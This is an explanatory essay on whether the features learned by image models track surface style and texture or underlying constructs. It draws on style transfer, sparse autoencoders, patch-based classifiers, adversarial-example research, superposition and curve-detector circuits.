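# Do the features of image models capture surface style or underlying constructs?

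## What is meant by a feature, by style and by an underlying construct

Image models are neural networks that take pictures as input or produce them as output. Engineers choose how a model learns, but they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by splitting the network's internal activity into parts, called features, and describing each one (a curve, a dog's snout, the colour red). They disagree about what these features are. Some think features mostly follow how an image looks, including its texture, colours and brushwork. Others think features follow what the look is evidence for, such as which animal is in the picture or how far away it is. Still others think this is the wrong distinction to make.

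Suppose one unit in a model responds strongly to a picture of a cat painted in the manner of Van Gogh. The unit might be detecting short curved strokes, a blue and yellow palette, oil paint, pointed ears, cats, pets or Van Gogh. More pictures can narrow this down. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes "cat" and "dog" features whose most strongly activating images included realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text. These images share hardly any texture or outline, so the features can't be brushstroke detectors. But the model learned from images paired with text, so a "cat" feature could be following the word "cat" at least as closely as the animal.

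Three kinds of image model matter for the dispute. A classifier takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, usually that of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as search or depth estimation. Two examples are CLIP, which was trained to match images to their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

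Image models pass numbers through a stack of layers, and a layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. In a convolutional network, the older design, each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and one filter's responses at every position form a feature map. A vision transformer, the design behind most current encoders, cuts the image into square patches, keeps a list of numbers for each patch and mixes information between patches layer by layer. If the list has n numbers, an activation can be pictured as an arrow in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of that space.

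### Four senses of "feature"

"Feature" can mean a property of the image, such as stripes or the presence of a cat. It can also mean something inside the model, usually a direction in activation space along which the activation moves as the property becomes more pronounced. It can also mean a unit of the model's computation, like a variable in a program, and often it just means a concept that a person can name.

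Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, attribute much of the misunderstanding about features to the use of the word for both a property and the thing inside the model that represents it. Philosophers have long distinguished the two, which separates the question of which properties a model represents from the question of how it represents them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the internal objects called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

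In the most careful early attempt to define a feature, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three tentative definitions. The first was any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as a feature, although it looks like a mixture of two. The second was a concept that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure discovered by a protein-folding model and not yet recognised by chemists. The third was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used this third definition while admitting that it is slightly circular. None of the three specifies whether a feature must capture surface style or an underlying construct. The paper's list of known vision features ranges from curve detectors to neurons for famous people and emotions.

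The computational sense is the most demanding. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, compares the researcher to someone working out what each variable represents in a program that has lost its variable names. This assumes that there is one program to recover, but a trained network may have no single clean algorithm. The convincing cases come from toy networks that learned tasks like modular addition, and even there researchers went through several accounts of one step before they had it right. And as *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out, a network could work entirely by manipulating such variables while many of them match no concept that anyone could interpret.

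A made-up classifier shows that something can be a feature in some of the four senses but not in others. The classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs in both photographs and paintings. At one of its layers, two numbers describe every image. The first is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second is +1 for a painting and −1 for a photograph, so the Van Gogh cat sits at (1, 1). The final layer uses only the first number to pick a label. Being a painting is a property of the image, has a direction in activation space and is easy to name, but it plays no part in computing the label. The diagonal through (1, 1) also has an obvious name, "painted cat", but the network has no single variable for painted cats. The year in which the artist finished the picture is a property with no direction at this layer.

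The layer has two features if we count the numbers that describe each image, and four if we count the kinds of picture it keeps apart. A list of every training image with its label would also reproduce the classifier's behaviour on those images. All three descriptions are accurate within their limits, and any of them can be useful for some purpose. But only the two numbers give a prediction about the label of something new, such as a bronze cat, which isn't on the list and doesn't fit any of the four kinds.

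Features in image models are usually defined geometrically. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), for example, defines a feature as a direction in the model's representation space. It is an open question whether a single direction is always enough. A July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread acknowledged that some features may span several dimensions, but argued that this would change little in practice as long as features still combine by addition and scaling.

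### Texture and shape, style and content, appearance and cause

People arguing about image models use "surface" and "underlying" for at least three contrasts without distinguishing them. The first is between texture and shape, which are both geometric. A texture is a local pattern that repeats, so a small patch is enough to recognise it, while shape is structure that does not repeat, such as a whole outline or the contour of one ear. The second is between style, which is how a picture looks, and content, which is what it shows. The third is between an appearance and its cause, such as a species, a distance or a light source, which a viewer infers from the picture. An underlying construct is a cause in this sense, because it can stay the same while the appearance changes.

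| What is in the picture | Texture or shape | Style or content | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zebra's stripes | Texture | Content | The species |
| A cat's outline | Shape | Content | The species, the pose |
| Swirling brushstrokes | Texture, with some local shape | Style | The painter, the medium |
| Floorboards that converge | Both | Content | The depth of the room |

The zebra is the awkward case. Its stripes repeat, and a patch of hide is enough to recognise them, so anyone who thinks in terms of texture and shape will call them surface. But they are part of what a picture of a zebra shows, and a watercolour of a zebra keeps them. They are also excellent evidence of species, probably better than the outline, which a zebra very nearly shares with a horse. Suppose a classifier answers "zebra" because of the stripes. It relies on texture, and by that route it gets the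 species right. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this classifier and still disagree about whether it has learned surface or construct. (Experimenters pull such cues apart with cue-conflict images, which give the shape of one class the texture of another.)

Brushstrokes raise the opposite problem. They are as clear a case of style as any, but "Van Gogh" is the name of a person, and his dark early pictures look little like his bright late ones. A model that grouped the two would have inferred the painter from appearance, much as a model infers a species. Philosophers of art disagree about whether style is a matter of appearance at all.

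The contrast between appearance and cause is also the hardest to test. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation one of cats, as opposed to dogs or "cat-shaped things". Possible answers include the inputs that activate it, the outputs it drives, the examples in the training data and its relations to other representations. If every cat-shaped thing in the test images is a cat, the inputs alone cannot show whether the representation is of cats or of cat-shaped things. Researchers have to find or make images where the two differ.

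### Style as a statistic

To put style into a computer one needs something to calculate. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, supplied it, and with it the technique of style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. They started from VGG, a convolutional network that had already learned to recognise objects. Write $F_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer. The style of the image at that layer is the Gram matrix

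$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

which has one entry for every pair of filters. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) gives the plain reading: $G_{ij}$ tells how often features $i$ and $j$ appear together.

A small case makes this concrete. Let filter 1 respond to curved strokes and filter 2 to yellow, and let the image have four positions. The strokes give responses (2, 0, 1, 0) and the yellow gives (1, 3, 0, 0). Then

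- $G_{11} = 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5$
- $G_{22} = 1 + 9 + 0 + 0 = 10$
- $G_{12} = 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2$

Suppose the order of the positions is reversed, with the two responses at each position kept together. The strokes become (0, 1, 0, 2), the yellow becomes (0, 0, 3, 1), and the three sums are still 5, 10 and 2. Any other shuffle that keeps the pairs together gives the same sums, because it only changes the order in which the products are added. Breaking up the pairs can change the matrix. If the strokes move to (0, 2, 1, 0) while the yellow stays in its original order, (1, 3, 0, 0), $G_{12}$ goes from 2 to 6. The Gram matrix therefore reflects whether curved strokes tend to be yellow, but not where they are in the picture.

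The measure ignores position by design, because it comes from work on texture. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that textures are by definition stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same all over the image, so a model of texture should not depend on position. As a result, the measure treats style and texture as the same thing, and a zebra's stripes count as style. The measure also captures some shape, because it discards the positions of a layer's responses rather than those of pixels, and in the upper layers each response covers a large region of the image. Gatys and colleagues found that as they added higher layers, the structures carried over from the painting grew in size and complexity.

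Content, in their scheme, is the activations themselves at one fairly high layer, positions included. To make a new picture they began with white noise and adjusted its pixels, leaving the network alone, so as to minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{content}} + \beta\,L_{\text{style}}.$$

The content term is half the sum of squared differences between the new picture's activations and the photograph's. The style term compares the new picture's Gram matrices with the painting's at five layers, which are weighted equally. The original paper set the ratio of content weight to style weight, α/β, to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and rendered a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of paintings by Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The 2016 follow-up applied the method to a photograph of a cat, using 500 optimisation steps.

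The results looked good, and the paper called the network's representations of content and style separable because one can vary either independently and get a meaningful picture. It also said that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no image matches both exactly, and the ratio α/β sets the compromise.

Researchers calculate the Gram matrix from a classifier's activations, so a convincing picture does not imply that the classifier calculates it too, or has any feature for style. Much of the effect comes from the statistic itself and does not depend on training. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reproduced the structure of reference textures with a single layer of untrained filters.

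The Gram matrix is one of several statistics that can be used to represent style. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017), Li, Wang and colleagues proved that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (a standard measure of the distance between two distributions) with a second-order polynomial kernel. On this account, style transfer makes the responses in the new picture follow the same distribution as the responses in the painting. The other ways of aligning distributions that they tried also gave appealing pictures. The review *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) also treats the Gram matrix as one option among several.

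The Gram matrix also cannot distinguish a set of responses from the same set with every sign flipped, because each entry is a sum of products of two responses. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) observes this and reports that style transfer works significantly worse on a version of VGG that centres its responses on zero. It suggests that the sign ambiguity is a major reason. This leaves a broad working definition of style as the distribution of local features, wherever they fall in the image, and the Gram matrix as a formula that captures part of it.

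### Tools for finding and testing features

The easiest way to describe a feature is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. This is less reliable when properties tend to occur together. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) note in *From Activation to Intervention* that texture and colour often appear in the same patches, so two features with different meanings can have nearly identical top images.

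In transformers, even the location of a feature's peak activation can be misleading, because each layer mixes information across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in a CLIP encoder, which they label "Despair", whose activation peaked on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature also needed a frowning face in the picture. They checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand and found that such mismatches were scarce before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

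A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell paintings from photographs, the activations contain that information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, and that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information. For example, a probe would perfectly identify paintings from the activations of the cat-and-dog classifier, even though the cat-or-dog label never depends on whether the image is a painting.

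Something similar happens in trained networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) set up tasks in which different features had matching computational roles, and found surprising gaps between what the networks represented and what they computed. A feature can therefore be prominent in a network's representations without being important to its computation.

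An intervention goes further by changing the activations, or one property of the input, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the cat-and-dog classifier, flipping the first number changes the output from "cat" to "dog", while flipping the second has no effect. Changing a feature's value inside the model is called steering. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* steers a feature in an encoder given a blank white image, then has a language model describe the image. Because the image is blank, anything in the description must come from the feature or from the language model's guesses.

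Gu and colleagues produce a picture instead of a description. If $z$ is a feature's value at a patch and $w$ its direction, they replace the patch's activation $h$ by

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

and decode the result back into an image. At γ = 1 nothing changes, at γ = 0 the feature is gone, and larger values exaggerate it.

To find out whether such pictures help, they gave a language model an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activates the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. On a collection of bird photographs, with the encoder DINOv3, a verbal description scored 62.8%, top images 66.3%, and top images with the reconstructions 68.2%. Adding images with low activation to the top images raised the score more, to 73.0%, and all three together reached 74.8%. On ImageNet, with the same encoder, adding the reconstructions to the top images lowered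 the score from 74.7% to 71.4%. So seeing an intervention helps a little when categories differ in fine detail, but it can lower the score elsewhere.

All of these tools need a list of directions to examine. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely present. In their toy network, five features pass through a two-dimensional layer. When all five are always present, training keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is absent 90% of the time, each gets its own direction, and the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

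Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so if all directions have equal length, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and at cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the negative values, and a small negative offset applied before it can remove the 0.31. This works as long as two features are rarely active at once. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper acknowledges that this toy result doesn't settle whether real networks use superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* relays the point that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either, since a layer may have no more features than dimensions but represent them in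 directions at an angle to the neurons.

If features are in superposition, one has to search for their directions, and the usual instrument for the search is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the form that Han and colleagues give,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d)), \qquad \hat h = W_d z - b_h,$$

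where $z$ has many more entries than $h$, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. It also weakens features that should be active, a side effect that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) mentions when discussing early SAEs. The later Top-k design keeps only the k largest entries.

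That objective has no term for meaning. SAEs trained on vision models do find object parts, textures and other attributes that people recognise, but, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes, the measures researchers use to monitor training do not test whether a feature corresponds to a concept. The Monosemanticity Score, which is meant to assess interpretability, measures how similar a feature's top images are to one another. A feature could score high if its top images were all Van Gogh landscapes or all cats, so a high score does not show what the images have in common.

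The sparsity term alone can determine whether an SAE's features capture surface or construct. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the Van Gogh cat sits at (1, 1). An SAE with four directions of length 1 along the axes (cat, dog, painting, photograph) rebuilds the image exactly with two features at strength 1, so the sparsity term, leaving out λ, is 2. An SAE with four directions of length 1 along the diagonals (painted cat, photographed cat, painted dog, photographed dog) also rebuilds it exactly, but with one feature at strength √2, so the term is about 1.41. The diagonals also give a lower term for the other three kinds of picture, so training favours them. A researcher looking through the resulting dictionary would find no feature for cats and none for painting, although the layer has a separate number for each.

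## The case that image models learn surface statistics

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training images, and any pattern that predicts the label helps. Pointed ears predict "cat", but so might a sofa in the background or a regularity in fur texture a few pixels wide. The usual training objective has no term that separates patterns caused by the animal's anatomy from patterns caused by how people photograph cats. So if local image statistics predict the labels well enough, a network can become very accurate without representing whatever produced those statistics.

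Jo and Bengio (2017) point out in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that a network that had learned only superficial cues would still score well on a test, because training and test images usually share those cues. They wanted to explain why convolutional networks classified new photographs extremely well, sometimes better than people, but failed on adversarial examples, which are images with changes so small that a person would still classify them correctly. They hypothesized that the networks tend to learn surface regularities rather than abstractions, and that adversarial changes destroy those regularities.

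### Filtering out frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry the fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low and middle frequencies, so a picture can stay recognisable after some of its waves are deleted. Jo and Bengio deleted waves to change an image's statistics without changing the object in it.

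They worked with two collections of 32 × 32 pixel images: SVHN, which contains house numbers, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They made two filtered copies of each. The low-frequency copy lost every wave above a cut-off, which blurs the picture. For the randomly filtered copy, they dropped each wave with a probability of 10% and applied the same random selection to every image. Then they trained networks on one version and tested them on all three. A 200-layer network made these errors on CIFAR-10:

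| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors on blurred photographs as on ordinary ones. The widest gap, about 28 points, appeared when a network trained on randomly filtered images was tested on blurred ones. A 92-layer network had nearly the same gaps, so extra depth hardly helped. The gaps were smaller on images of house numbers, at most about 8 points.

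Jo and Bengio concluded that the networks of the time were not really learning high-level abstractions. That seems too strong to me. In the table, the network trained on ordinary photographs still classified about 77% of the blurred ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The network trained on blurred images even did slightly better on sharp images than on blurred ones. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) gives a more moderate interpretation of the experiment, in which networks generalise partly through abstraction and partly through surface regularities.

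Training on all three versions cut the gap to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio suspected that the network had only become superficially robust to these particular filters, rather than learning the concepts. They may be right, but if so, the test can only count against a network, because a gap is taken as evidence of surface learning and closing it is taken as evidence of superficial robustness. A fairer test would use a filter that was not used in training.

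The test also depends on people still being able to recognise the objects after filtering, and Jo and Bengio support this with sample images. They left out MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because filtering made the digits hard to recognise. The 2019 paper did apply the filters to MNIST. In one version, the digits 0 to 4 had one pattern in training, the digits 5 to 9 had another, and the test images had a third. This design tests reliance on the pattern more directly, because the pattern predicts the label in training but not in the test. However, a network's failure means less if people would struggle with the same images.

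### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images from small patches, each processed separately. They modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that each response in its top layer depended on a square of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores over the image. Averaging discards the patches' positions, so these networks, called BagNets, cannot use how the patches are arranged. A BagNet would give a higher "bicycle" score to an image of five loose wheels than to an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

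The ImageNet pictures in these experiments were 224 pixels wide, so a 17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of the picture and a 33-pixel patch about 2%. With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 80.5% of images, which matches AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular in computer vision. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%. Older methods that counted local features had reached at most 75%.

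The image patches that contributed most to each class show which features the networks used. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up like a trophy for photographs. Lettering was the main evidence for book jackets, and one picture of a miniskirt with prominent letters was misclassified as "book jacket".

These accuracies show that ImageNet can be solved fairly well from local evidence, but a network that processes the whole picture may solve it differently, so Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. In one test, they used the Gram matrix to turn photographs into textures, which scrambles the objects in them. The accuracy of VGG-16, a version of the network used for style transfer, only fell from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the textures, although people find many of the textures hard to recognise.

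Another test covered several separated patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the effect of covering them all should equal the sum of the individual effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks. Covering the 100 small squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet reduced the average probability for the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, but only to 0.37 in the 152-layer ResNet. The better networks resembled BagNets less, so it is risky to extend the result to today's models.

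There is also a difference between local and superficial. The 33-pixel patches can hold an eye or a beak, and BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. A beak is part of what the picture shows, and it is evidence of a bird for reasons of anatomy. Fingers are evidence of a tench only because of how anglers pose. BagNets used both, so their success is better evidence that classifiers can ignore arrangement than that they ignore objects. (Cue-conflict images, which revealed a bias towards texture in classifiers trained on ImageNet, test a different claim.)

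### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some of the patterns that predict labels may be invisible to us. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is close to the broadest of the definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered, and it says nothing about directions in activation space. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

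$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those too small to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

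Suppose cats ($y = +1$) and dogs ($y = -1$) are equally common, and one feature depends on the shape of the ears. It equals $y$ in 90% of images and $-y$ in the rest, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the allowed changes can move it by at most 0.1, its worst-case score is 0.7 and it is robust. A second feature depends on a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It equals $y$ in 95% of images and $-y$ in the rest, so its usefulness is 0.9. If the allowed changes can move it by 2, its worst-case score is −1.1. Ordinary training gives the second feature more weight because it predicts better and no adversary has altered the training images.

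A pattern can be this faint and still predict well because a network can add up evidence from thousands of pixels. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. In a simplified example, each number in a cat image is raised or lowered by 0.05 according to a fixed pattern, and each number in a dog image is shifted by the same amount the opposite way. Each number also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, so any single number barely helps to tell cats from dogs. But averaging all 3,072, after flipping the sign of those that the cat pattern lowers, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.018, and the average then has the right sign about 99.7% of the time. Shifting every number by 0.1 against an image's pattern reverses that pattern, even though each shift is only a tenth of the standard deviation of a single number. Real pixels aren't independent, so this only illustrates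 the principle.

It is less clear why people miss such patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our eyes may not be sharp enough, or that we may be unable to grasp high-frequency patterns spread across an image. In an experiment it describes, people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them. So some of these patterns may not be entirely invisible to people.

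To find out whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a wrong class, and made a tiny change to the image that caused a trained network to choose that class. Then they relabelled the image to match. A picture of a cat might still look exactly like a cat but carry the label "dog", so to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

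When the wrong classes were picked at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all images of a given class got the same wrong label. If every cat is labeled "dog", a network that relies on ears and tails will learn to call cats dogs and will get ordinary test images wrong. The network still scored 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% with randomly picked classes and 64.4% in the harder version.

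This result goes further than the BagNet result in one respect, because the network also learned from the invisible changes in the harder version, where the visible shapes already predicted the training labels well. Ilyas and colleagues also found the reverse effect when they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them). A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images became fairly robust. A network trained on images rebuilt from a standard network's features was accurate but had almost no robustness.

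### Are adversarial examples evidence of surface features?

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical respondents, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabelling result. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how to interpret the result.

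The tiny changes might have contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a simple linear model restricted to provably robust features. The model scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the randomly relabelled images, so part of the original result could come from visible features. It scored 6.81%, below chance, after training on the harder version. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in the harder version.

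Eric Wallace, another respondent, trained a new network on a different kind of wrong label, an old network's mistakes, and it gained some accuracy on real test data. This suggests that the labels pass on whatever the old network had learned, which may be visible to people. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on a green background "frog". A second network trained on that label would pick up the association and get some real frogs right. Because a green background is visible, Wallace's experiments support the general claim about predictive shortcuts more than the claim about invisible ones.

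Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The method searches for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right answer. With a cap on how much any pixel could change, standard adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's fooled it 0.8% of the time. When the harder relabelling test was repeated with these examples, the new network gave ordinary images the correct label only 2.5% of the time and the false label it had learned 75.9% of the time.

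Nakkiran also made a classifier fragile on a task with nothing subtle to learn. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. This weakens Jo and Bengio's argument that sensitivity to adversarial examples is a sign that a network has not learned abstractions, because the sensitivity here came from memorising wrong labels.

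Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that a model won't necessarily learn such features just because a dataset contains them. Nakkiran's deeper objection was that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that gives the same values on all natural images, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. This seems right about the definition, but it doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment, which shows that a new network can learn to classify real images from some of these patterns.

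Superposition could also explain adversarial vulnerability, even if the features aren't superficial. An attacker can exploit the overlap between feature directions. If a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The change to the image would look like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "dog". Elhage and colleagues saw vulnerability rise with superposition in their toy networks, but hesitated to say how much this matters in practice.

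Gorton and Lewis (2025) followed this up in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ResNet18 networks with different degrees of robustness. At a given sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. In the last stage of the network, strong adversarial examples activated 2.8 times as many SAE features as clean images.

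Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. Better SAE reconstruction after adversarial training also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training removes non-robust features, as they hold, an SAE has less to reconstruct and its error should fall. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling result arises because adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they didn't test this.

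Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. In small synthetic networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). As two networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted structure in vision transformers, mostly ones with a narrow layer inserted to force superposition. They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to explanations based on the data.

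If superposition causes much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples, a network could have good features for ears and cats and still be easy to fool with noise. Adversarial examples would then be evidence of how the network packs its features together, but little evidence about whether those features capture surface style or underlying constructs.

The Distill discussion also shows that "surface" covers two different things. Reiichiro Nakano found that style transfer, which usually fails with ResNets, works with an adversarially trained one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then found that the early layers of VGG, which style transfer relies on, are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. So the brushwork and colour that people call style seem to depend on robust, visible features. The patterns in the relabelling experiment are neither style nor content as people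 understand them, so evidence that a network uses these patterns is not evidence that it represents style.

### From classifiers to other image models

The original experiments all used classifiers from 2019 or earlier. The 2025 studies of superposition used ResNet18 and fairly small vision transformers, and they tested how adversarial attacks work without repeating the Fourier, patch or relabelling experiments. None of these studies directly measured what CLIP, DINOv2 or a current diffusion model has learned.

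The general argument can still be applied to models trained on captions or missing pixels instead of labels, but it has two premises. The first is that training rewards anything that predicts the target, which is true for all of these targets. The second is that surface statistics predict the target well, and the experiments support this only for labels in collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge themselves thought that ImageNet was too easy to force a network to learn more, and called for tasks that local regularities cannot solve. A caption may depend on how objects relate to one another, and a generated room looks wrong if its walls and furniture are shown from different viewpoints. Training on those targets may therefore reward a model more for representing properties of the scene, such as its depth.

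## The case that image models learn underlying constructs

Jo and Bengio judged networks by how they behaved on altered images. Researchers who argue that image models learn underlying constructs have mostly looked for abstractions inside the networks. They claim that some internal variables track an object, the layout of a scene or an idea even when its appearance changes a great deal, and that altering such a variable changes the output to match. For example, a "dog" variable should respond to dogs of any colour facing either way, and increasing it in a classifier should make the label "dog" more likely.

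The claim that image models learn underlying constructs is about only some of their variables, so it is compatible with much of the evidence that networks use surface patterns. BagNets classify much of ImageNet correctly from small patches, but a network that processes whole images may represent whole objects as well. There is also a reason to expect training to produce variables for underlying constructs, at least in generators. In a picture of a room, a chair's distance affects its size, its sharpness and which other objects it hides. A generator could learn separate rules linking these properties to one another, but computing distance once and letting the others depend on it is simpler and keeps the picture consistent.

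### Curves, dog heads and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies individual neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. It proposes that features are the basic units of a network and that the weights between them form circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. Its best-documented example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

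They gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. When they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to excite a neuron as much as possible, curves appeared (other researchers have since raised doubts about this technique). The ImageNet pictures that excited the neuron most had curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves excited it too, but straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started to respond.

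The other three kinds of evidence came from the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position, connects each curve neuron to a simpler curve neuron earlier in the network. The positive weights lie along an arc, so short pieces of curve that line up along it raise the later neuron's activation, and pieces with the opposite orientation lower it. In a simplified version, the arc passes through five positions, each matching piece adds 1 and each opposing piece subtracts 1. A smooth arc through all five scores 5. A curly texture such as wool might have two matching pieces, two opposing pieces and a gap, which would score 0.

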